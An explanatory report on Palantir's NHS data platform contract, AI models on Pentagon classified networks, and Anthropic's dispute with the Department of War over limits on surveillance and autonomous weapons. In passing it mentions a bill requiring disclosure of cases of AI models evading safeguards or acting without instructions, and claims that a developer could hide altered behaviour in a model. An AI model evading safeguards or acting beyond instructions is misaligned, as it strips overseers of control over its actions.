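If a trust's analysts use the platform to write a tool for filling cancelled operating slots, the trust can take the code and data elsewhere, because the code is in common languages such as Python and the data are in open formats. But it needs another platform to run the tool on, and new connections to each of the hospital's old systems. Mosley accepted the need for new connections when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, pressed him on it.

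Wrigley, who had spent a long time reading the contract, was worried about its term on "know-how", all of which belonged to Palantir. He told Gill he had not seen such a term in a contract before. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised the NHS to get a warranty that its data model contains none of a supplier's intellectual property. He also thought the supplier would have learnt a great deal about how hospitals work, and that taxpayers had paid for that knowledge. Such knowledge is a form of privileged access that a ban on reusing patient data does not cover.

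### Has it helped patients?

Gill told the health committee in June 2026 that 139 trusts were using the platform and 170 had signed up, along with 35 integrated care boards. She credited it with helping 100,000 patients have procedures. Bhayat added that 94,000 patients had benefited from a tool that helps cancer teams track cases, and that the NHS had used the platform to set up vaccination programmes within weeks. The government also says the platform speeds up cancer diagnosis. A previous minister had estimated the eventual benefit at up to £2.4 billion.

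NHS England's figures cannot show that the platform improved care. They record what happened at hospitals that use it, and those hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic and introducing other software at the time. A blog from Brighton and Sussex Medical School nonetheless concluded from the figures that patients were undeniably getting better care. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the committee that nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform. The evaluation of DeepMind's much smaller kidney app did include a comparison hospital.

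Waiting lists are a particularly awkward measure of the platform's effect. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, explained that a trust can shorten its list quickly by removing people who have died, already had treatment or no longer need it. This is useful, but it does not mean that anyone else sees a doctor sooner, and a trust can do it without the platform.

Foxglove reported in June that a third of trusts using the tools were performing fewer operations than before, and in July that the statistics watchdog had criticised claims about the platform. The June finding has the same weakness as NHS England's, because strikes or building work can also reduce the number of operations. According to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*, the health committee noted that NHS England had acknowledged a lack of evidence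 for the claimed benefits.

The number of trusts signing up is weak evidence that hospitals want the platform. Rob Thompson, the chief technology officer for the health department and NHS England, took it as a sign of demand, but NHS England's October 2025 planning guidance had told trusts that they "should" sign up. Officials later said that signing up was not compulsory and that trusts with better tools could keep them.

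Several areas had built their own tools. Hennessy said that Greater Manchester's regional system could match anything Palantir offered to his board, and that it also included family doctors' records. Bartlett, in *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, called this a false equivalence, because a regional analytics system does a different job from software that helps run a hospital. Hennessy had drawn the same distinction in his evidence. Every hospital trust in Greater Manchester uses some of the platform's tools. The evidence suggests the platform helps hospitals that previously relied on spreadsheets, but it is much less clear what it adds elsewhere.

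### Objections and replies

Onwurah asked Mosley whether Palantir had bought its way into the NHS. He rejected this and called the £1 deal "try-before-you-buy", like a newspaper subscription with cheap first issues. She replied that small firms cannot afford to work for nothing. Leaving Foundry was also harder than switching newspapers, because the NHS needed two further contracts, worth about £37 million, to keep it running while looking for a replacement. US agencies have since accepted AI tools at similarly token prices.

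NHS England points out that many assessors chose Palantir in 2023 using set criteria. This answers the charge that someone rigged the tender, but it does not show that the bidders started on equal terms, because Palantir had already spent three years learning the NHS's data.

MPs were also uneasy about the company's contacts. Palantir was a client of Global Counsel, the advisory firm that Peter Mandelson co-founded, and the Prime Minister visited Palantir's Washington office in early 2025, when Mandelson was ambassador there. Mosley said that the visit had gone through the proper channels. In 2026 Ben Coleman, a Labour MP, listed press reports linking senior health officials to Palantir or its partners. Gill believed that none of them had taken part in awarding the contract.

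Complaints about secrecy began when NHS England first published the contract with much of the text blacked out. In a 2025 motion, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, complained of a "lack of transparency" about how the platform would store and process data. Bhayat told MPs that NHS England publishes almost everything about the platform. NHS England's website provides uptake figures and a summary of the contract, but it describes the published document as "a version of the full contract", and outsiders cannot check the summary against the blacked-out text.

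Mosley called the technical risk of lock-in "extremely low". He said the Cabinet Office, for example, had moved its data and code out of Foundry when a border monitoring contract ended. Wrigley had heard that Palantir resisted that closure. Gill pointed to the Homes for Ukraine scheme, which had also left Palantir. NHS England lists further protections, including data export at any time, exit terms and a marketplace where other companies can offer applications.

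Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has a safety deposit box. A trust that changes banks can take the contents of its box, but has to leave behind the tools it used in the vault. He confirmed that the trusts most at risk are those that had little before and built everything on Foundry. These trusts also benefit most, which is the strongest argument for the platform, but their dependence on it is the main reason it would be hard to remove. Staff cuts make this worse. The government has told integrated care boards to halve their costs, and Hennessy said they had lost digital specialists they needed.

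Public distrust is the hardest objection to address through the contract. In the same motion, the BMA called Palantir an unacceptable partner, citing its policing software in the US and its links to the US government. Mosley replied that the union had "chosen ideology over patient interest". Gill argued that the NHS cannot choose suppliers by political preference, and that patients care about who controls their data. But according to a *Guardian* report that MPs raised, her own department had advised ministers that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform and to include family doctors' records. If doctors or patients withhold data because of the supplier, the platform becomes less useful, however strong the legal protections are.

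### The decision to extend

NHS England had committed to three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more, up to March 2031. Officials and journalists called the end of the first three years, in February or March 2027, a break clause. Coleman pointed out that this was misleading, because the contract would end unless ministers chose to extend it. If they did not, NHS England had to give 90 days' notice.

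In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) recommended letting the contract end. It proposed an in-house or UK-owned replacement and a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. The committee called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to The Stack's *Palantir "a point of weakness" say MPs calling to cut NHS ties*. On 9 July the Health and Social Care Committee's *Correspondence to Minister Gill* (2026) gave the same advice, citing public mistrust, weak evidence of benefit and the existence of alternatives.

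Ministers did not have to follow either recommendation. NHS England's commercial staff were already reviewing the contract, and Bhayat said the review would stay internal and go to ministers for approval. On 6 November Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that, according to the review, changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive.

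Ten days later James Frith, the third minister to answer for the platform that year, told MPs that the contract would run until March 2029. *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reported that the formal search for a successor would begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the new contract would favour open standards. Foreign firms may bid, but he did not say whether Palantir could.

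Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project celebrated an end date and a transition starting in January (*WIN*, 2026). Foxglove thought the lock-in it had warned about had happened. Hegarty reported that Palantir's chief lobbyist had emailed MPs that morning, calling the extension a "certainty" and describing how the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts. Palantir publicly welcomed the decision as good news for patients.

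### Why the break clause had little force

The contract had unusually good exit terms, since NHS England could leave by doing nothing, but hospitals would still have needed a platform the next day. Bhayat told MPs that the last procurement had taken more than 15 months. On that timetable, NHS England needed to open a tender by about the end of 2025 to have a replacement for early 2027, before either committee had given its advice. Thompson estimated that changing supplier takes one to three years in all, and warned that improvements to the platform would stop in the meantime.

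By the time the review started, ministers could no longer leave the contract without disruption. Hennessy thought in June that there was still time, depending on what the NHS wanted to buy, but Bhayat could not say whether a new supplier could be ready by March. The government's reason for extending the contract, continuity of care, was fair by November, but it also resulted from not preparing an alternative earlier, which the contract's exit terms could not make up for.

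The clause still gave MPs a date to organise around and forced ministers to defend the contract in public, and ministers have now promised a competition two years before the contract's latest possible end. Without the clause, the seven-year contract would probably have run to 2031 with less argument.

The new timetable leaves little room for delay. A tender that starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months would finish in January 2029, two months before the contract expires. One that starts in December 2027 would finish after the contract expires. If the 18 months do not include moving hospitals to a new system, ministers will again have to choose between disruption and an extension. The contract still has two options to extend it by a year. In 2022, 2023 and 2026, NHS England extended Palantir's work in order to run a tender.

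Better evidence will arrive too late to help much. NHS England appointed independent evaluators, led by Imperial College London, in February 2026, more than two years into the contract. Coleman asked why they would report only after the decision on extension, and Bhayat replied that the evaluation had always been a separate process. The evaluators' final report is due in 2029, by which time the NHS should have chosen its next supplier.

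## AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks

Palantir also owns one of the US military's main AI systems, which grew out of a project that Google abandoned. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage with machine learning, because its analysts could not watch all the video. Google helped build the software. When its employees learnt of this in 2018, thousands signed a letter of protest and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Technology companies adopted such principles partly in response to the Maven controversy, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

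The Pentagon continued with other contractors. Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images, drone video and other sensor data, and licenses it to the Army, according to Tech Policy Press. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and won another Pentagon AI contract five months later.

### How general-purpose models got in

The early Maven models did one job, but the models the Pentagon buys today can draft orders, write code and summarise intelligence reports. One contract can therefore cover uses that nobody had in mind at signing, so the wording on permitted use matters more than it did in 2017.

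The first contracts were prototype agreements. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Defense Department's work on AI, chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each award was worth up to $200 million and had a two-year term, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). The CDAO expected the awards to teach the companies about national security needs as well as spread AI through the department (CDAO, 2025). A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited that report in a letter about xAI's chatbot, Grok.

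In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website where Defense Department staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). The trade site DefenseScoop reported that the launch was hasty (cited in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join in February, but ChatGPT and Grok went live only on 31 August, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Google was therefore the site's only chatbot provider for almost nine months.

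In a strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). This wording lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's usage policy (its rules for customers) says. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Trump administration uses the name Department of War for the Defense Department.

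To win work under the same memorandum, suppliers must deliver new models to the military within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the danger that a model does something its makers and users did not intend. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that he left out the department's AI ethics principles. He did not rescind its policy on human involvement in the use of weapons, so commanders could interpret the two documents differently.

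Hegseth also let CDAO order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic named Dalton argued that this power, combined with the "any lawful use" clause, effectively ends data ownership within the department because contractors could use intelligence data for any lawful purpose. Dalton seems to misread the clause, which covers the department's use of a company's model and gives the company no rights over the department's data. Most of the contract terms that determine what contractors may keep or learn from that data are unpublished.

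xAI was the first of the three companies in this section to reach a new agreement for classified work. On 12 January Hegseth announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks, including classified ones, although the chatbot had recently produced sexualised images of children. The two sides reached a deal in February. OpenAI followed on 27 February, the day the department moved against Anthropic, which had refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's agreement became public in the spring.

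On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave the purpose as "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are grades for cloud systems based on the sensitivity of their data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

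The arrangement was less finished than the announcement suggested. Oracle joined hours after the first press release, and some companies were still settling details of their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department did not disclose any sums or say when the models would be available.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

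OpenAI's terms are the best documented because the company published extracts on 28 February and further wording on 2 March in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They begin by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department decides its own operational requirements and the extracts do not name the protocols, so any real limit has to come from the clauses that follow.

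OpenAI's public red line, which has no exceptions, is that the military may not use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract's restriction that the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Similarly, the contract bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where one of these requires a person's approval.

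The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not use the phrase "human control". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explained, in work quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), that a person may assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive also allows waivers for urgent military need. Read literally, the words "requires human control" might mean that the clause excludes almost nothing. A more generous reading would treat the directive's standard as a form of human control. It is unclear from the available sources which reading applies.

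The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws. Critics quickly saw a gap, because government agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and AI can combine them into detailed profiles of individuals. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, to rework the contract. The next day, the new terms had still not been formally signed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

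The new wording closes the gap for purchased data by barring the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired information. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for incidental collection, in which an agency targets a foreigner and also collects the messages of Americans in contact with that person. Searching those messages later for an American's name looks deliberate in ordinary English, but intelligence lawyers have long defined surveillance more narrowly. The new sentence also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

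OpenAI responds that the department told it that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the military was not planning any. Tech Policy Press, in an article on the questions OpenAI had left open, drew the opposite conclusion from Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic. It argued that the government must consider some such surveillance lawful, because Hegseth refused to accept a ban on it and insisted on use for any lawful purpose. That does not quite follow, since officials may have objected to a supplier setting any limits. But the dispute does suggest that OpenAI and the department could agree to the same wording and interpret it differently.

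According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. This would be a substantial limit, because the NSA does much of the surveillance that worries critics. However, OpenAI paraphrased the promise and did not include it in the contract language it quoted. The promise also applies only to the agencies, not to all intelligence work. The contract has a separate clause on "intelligence activities", so the parties evidently expected other parts of the department to use the system for some of these activities.

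A critic named Jain told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* disputed this, arguing that contract law does not usually work that way. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, noted that nobody outside can judge how this wording works without the full agreement, and that the Pentagon gets to interpret limits of this kind.

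The extracts give OpenAI some support, because they cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the date appears in a sentence about testing weapons systems, while the limit on autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy", with no date. The question of which version applies became practical in June, when President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

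OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract", but that it does not expect to need to. Termination is a weak remedy for three reasons. OpenAI would first have to discover a breach on a classified network. It would then have to give up the revenue and cut off every user, including those who had done nothing wrong. Finally, ordinary federal contracts usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and OpenAI has not published the term that would let it leave sooner.

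Trump's June order made it riskier for companies to object. It told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order also bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reported, which again makes the law the only limit.

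### What depends on OpenAI itself

In addition to its contract terms, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It runs a safety stack (the classifiers, refusals and monitoring around a model) and says it has "full discretion" over that stack. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI argues that these measures protect its red lines better than the practice of other labs, which had loosened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

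OpenAI presents these arrangements as part of the agreement, but the contract language it quoted contains only the limits on use. The published language does not require the department to accept a refusal from the model or to let OpenAI's staff see how soldiers use it. Unless the full contract contains such terms, the protections last only as long as OpenAI wants to keep them and the department tolerates them. OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack also allows it to loosen those safeguards without outside approval.

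Cloud deployment keeps a model out of weapons that must choose targets after losing their connection, but it does much less about a model at headquarters that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator without at least a few seconds to think becomes a rubber stamp, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. OpenAI's classifiers could plausibly flag a request to follow a named American, but they would have more trouble telling whether a file of phone locations included Americans or how the department had acquired it.

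Even so, the safety stack is the only protection in the agreement that works before any harm occurs, because a model can stop a use by refusing the request. Lawyers can argue about the word "intentionally" only after the event.

### The reported Google terms

Google has not published its contract. The details come from *The Information*, a technology news site, which relied on an anonymous source, and Reuters could not verify them. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Google's public sector arm described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, publicly described terms similar to the reported ones.

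| | OpenAI, from published extracts | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Target selection | Not mentioned | Included in the wording on weapons |
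| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through bought data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety filters | OpenAI has full discretion | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| If the company objects | It can terminate for a breach | It has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

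Google had proposed wording on surveillance and weapons during the negotiations, according to The Information. The resulting wording seems weaker than OpenAI's in most respects. The reported sentence, which 97.9 WEVE reproduced from Reuters, uses "is not intended for" and "should not", where OpenAI's contract uses "shall not". Its phrase about human oversight can also be read as applying to both surveillance and weapons, in which case the clause permits mass surveillance of Americans with proper human supervision. Google's wording is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because it covers the selection of targets.

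The larger difference is that OpenAI could refuse to remove a classifier, while Google has reportedly agreed to help change its safety filters when the government asks. Without a veto or control over the filters, Google would depend on the department to respect the wording of their agreement, which Turner called "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Google's employees protested in 2026, as they had over Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company went ahead. Fortune (2026) described them as having less influence than they had then. Google still turns down some military work, and Tom's Hardware reported that it left a $100 million drone-swarm programme. The terms of xAI's classified work are less clear because neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published them.

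### What each side gets

Developers earn money from these deals, but the amount is not public. The 2025 awards have a combined ceiling of $800 million, and the May announcement gave no figures. For companies as large as Google and Microsoft, the privileged access may be worth more than the fees. Their engineers obtain security clearances, which take time to get and which new rivals will lack. They also see how their models perform on work that the military does not describe in public. Hegseth's 30-day rule also favours suppliers that have already connected their systems to the department's.

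OpenAI also gained a seat in a working group that the department planned to set up with AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. A developer in the group can explain its concerns before the department writes a policy and argue against rules that would cost it money. The published description of the members includes no civil liberties groups, independent researchers or members of Congress. People also move between the department and AI developers. Joe Larson, who heads OpenAI's government business, used to be a senior Pentagon official.

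The department gets the newest commercial models without building its own. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the May agreements were "long overdue". She called the Pentagon "a world of paper" and thought AI could speed up much of its work. Michael stressed that having several suppliers is safer, since any one of them may fall behind or refuse to cooperate. Palantir's Maven system is evidence for this argument. By September 2026, Palantir had moved it from Anthropic's Claude to other models, Michael said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The AI model could be replaced within months, but Palantir's platform stayed, so the department may depend on the platform rather than the model.

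The department measures GenAI.mil's success by its use. In May it counted 1.3 million users, who had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. It said staff were cutting many tasks "from months to days". According to MeriTalk, the number of users had passed 1.7 million by the end of August, more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel.

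These figures show that people have tried the site, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the work or of how many people kept using it. Hegseth had also ordered officials to measure usage and to base future funding largely on usage and mission impact, which gives managers a reason to push the numbers up. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring a piece of work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another said they could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems, and complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the official count of hundreds of thousands of agents, though access may vary between offices. All of the official figures are for the unclassified site, and the department has published nothing comparable for the classified networks.

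### What Congress had not seen

Members of Congress began asking for the contract terms in March. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked suppliers which models they had provided and at which levels of classification. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth and Altman, citing lawyers who thought the exceptions in OpenAI's contract could permit domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

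On 6 July Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth again. Despite earlier requests, she complained, the department had revealed almost nothing about the eight agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The questions in Warren (2026) amount to a list of what Congress still lacked:

- the full text of the eight contracts, and whether their terms differ
- whether OpenAI's terms in May were still those of 28 February, and how xAI's compared
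- how the department chose the companies, in particular Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr.
- which limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons each contract contains
- whether the military uses AI at any stage of selecting targets, and how it checks the results
- whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, including data it has bought
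- whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance
- how the department tests competing models before deciding which to use for a task

Some of the answers, especially on targeting, are presumably classified. Secrecy is harder to justify for the clauses on permitted use, since OpenAI had published some of its own without apparent harm. Warren asked for replies by 20 July, unclassified where practicable. She also urged the seven companies other than OpenAI to release their contracts in full, according to *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Hegseth does not appear to have replied publicly.

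A single senator cannot compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can withhold money, but both need a majority. Losing bidders can rarely challenge prototype agreements. The Government Accountability Office has the right to see the department's records but can only recommend changes.

### Rules in the defence bills

Congress sets most rules for the Pentagon through an annual defence act. The act for 2026 requires a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027. The department has until January 2028, 20 months after the May 2026 announcement, to assess its major systems. If suppliers meet Hegseth's 30-day target, the military will have replaced its models several times by then.

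The definition of a major system also excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year. As Basumallik and colleagues pointed out, some of the most powerful systems with the most serious uses may have very few users, and classified work is an obvious place to find them. A more immediate provision requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, in an unclassified notice.

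The House passed its version of the 2027 act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and an update of the policy on autonomous weapons that would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate's draft had more detailed rules on autonomous weapons and used the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Writing that standard into law would answer part of the criticism of OpenAI's contract, because the department could no longer remove it by rewriting its own policy. Congress had not passed a final version by early December.

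In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, published a bill that would create a category of "high-consequence" AI applications, including nuclear command, intelligence support for lethal targeting and surveillance within the United States (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, she and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed reporting duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026) describes the main duties. Companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, and any past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour in a model.

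The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give the department much more information about its suppliers. As reported, however, it mainly covers the companies' duties to the Pentagon, while Warren asked mostly about what the Pentagon does with the models. The $100 million threshold may also exclude some of the May agreements, whose value the department has not disclosed.

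## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic was not among the eight companies that the Department of War announced in May 2026, although its Claude models were already running on classified networks. It had refused to accept "any lawful use" terms. In response, the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it excludes the product from those systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a trial judge set aside one as unlawful retaliation, and in September an appeals court upheld the other.

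### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic reached US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir. In November 2024 the two companies and Amazon Web Services announced that these agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. The government had already approved that environment for secret data, so Anthropic did not need to win approval itself. The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations that year, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified networks.

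Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases, described what followed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the company received one of the four prototype awards. Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers, apart from the argument over usage limits.

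The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that detects harmful requests and can step in, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the software cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the department to follow the usage policy, because it could not see the department's requests and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. OpenAI later kept far more control, since it runs its own classifiers on the department's requests.

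### The two restrictions

Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no person involved.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot site, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the official leading the talks. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans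 than its user intended. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about whether a supplier could hold the military to these limits than about the limits themselves.

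### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

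Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

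The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, and the appeals court dates it to 6 March. On 9 March Anthropic filed both lawsuits.

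### Two laws, two courts

The department relied on two statutes, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described soon after the designation. The statutes look similar but differ in whom they target and who reviews their use.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on attacks through the military's technology suppliers | The *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* of 2018 |
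| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, but the list extends to "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Government lawyers soon interpreted section 3252 much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately instructed otherwise.

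### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March and ruled against them in full on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because the main facts were undisputed. Her ruling covers Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation.

Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the department had cleared Anthropic for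 secret work, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, signing on 27 February would not have removed the risk. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made the security rationale harder to believe too, because that law treats a supplier as essential.

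Michael had also misunderstood the technology when he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that a new model might contain hidden changes. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, so only "trust" distinguished Anthropic from other developers.

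Lin also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the statute and that the department had denied the company a chance to respond. Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over contractors' unrelated business, and requires him to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees, one of the law's few outside checks, did not describe any milder measures he had considered. Lin accepted that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

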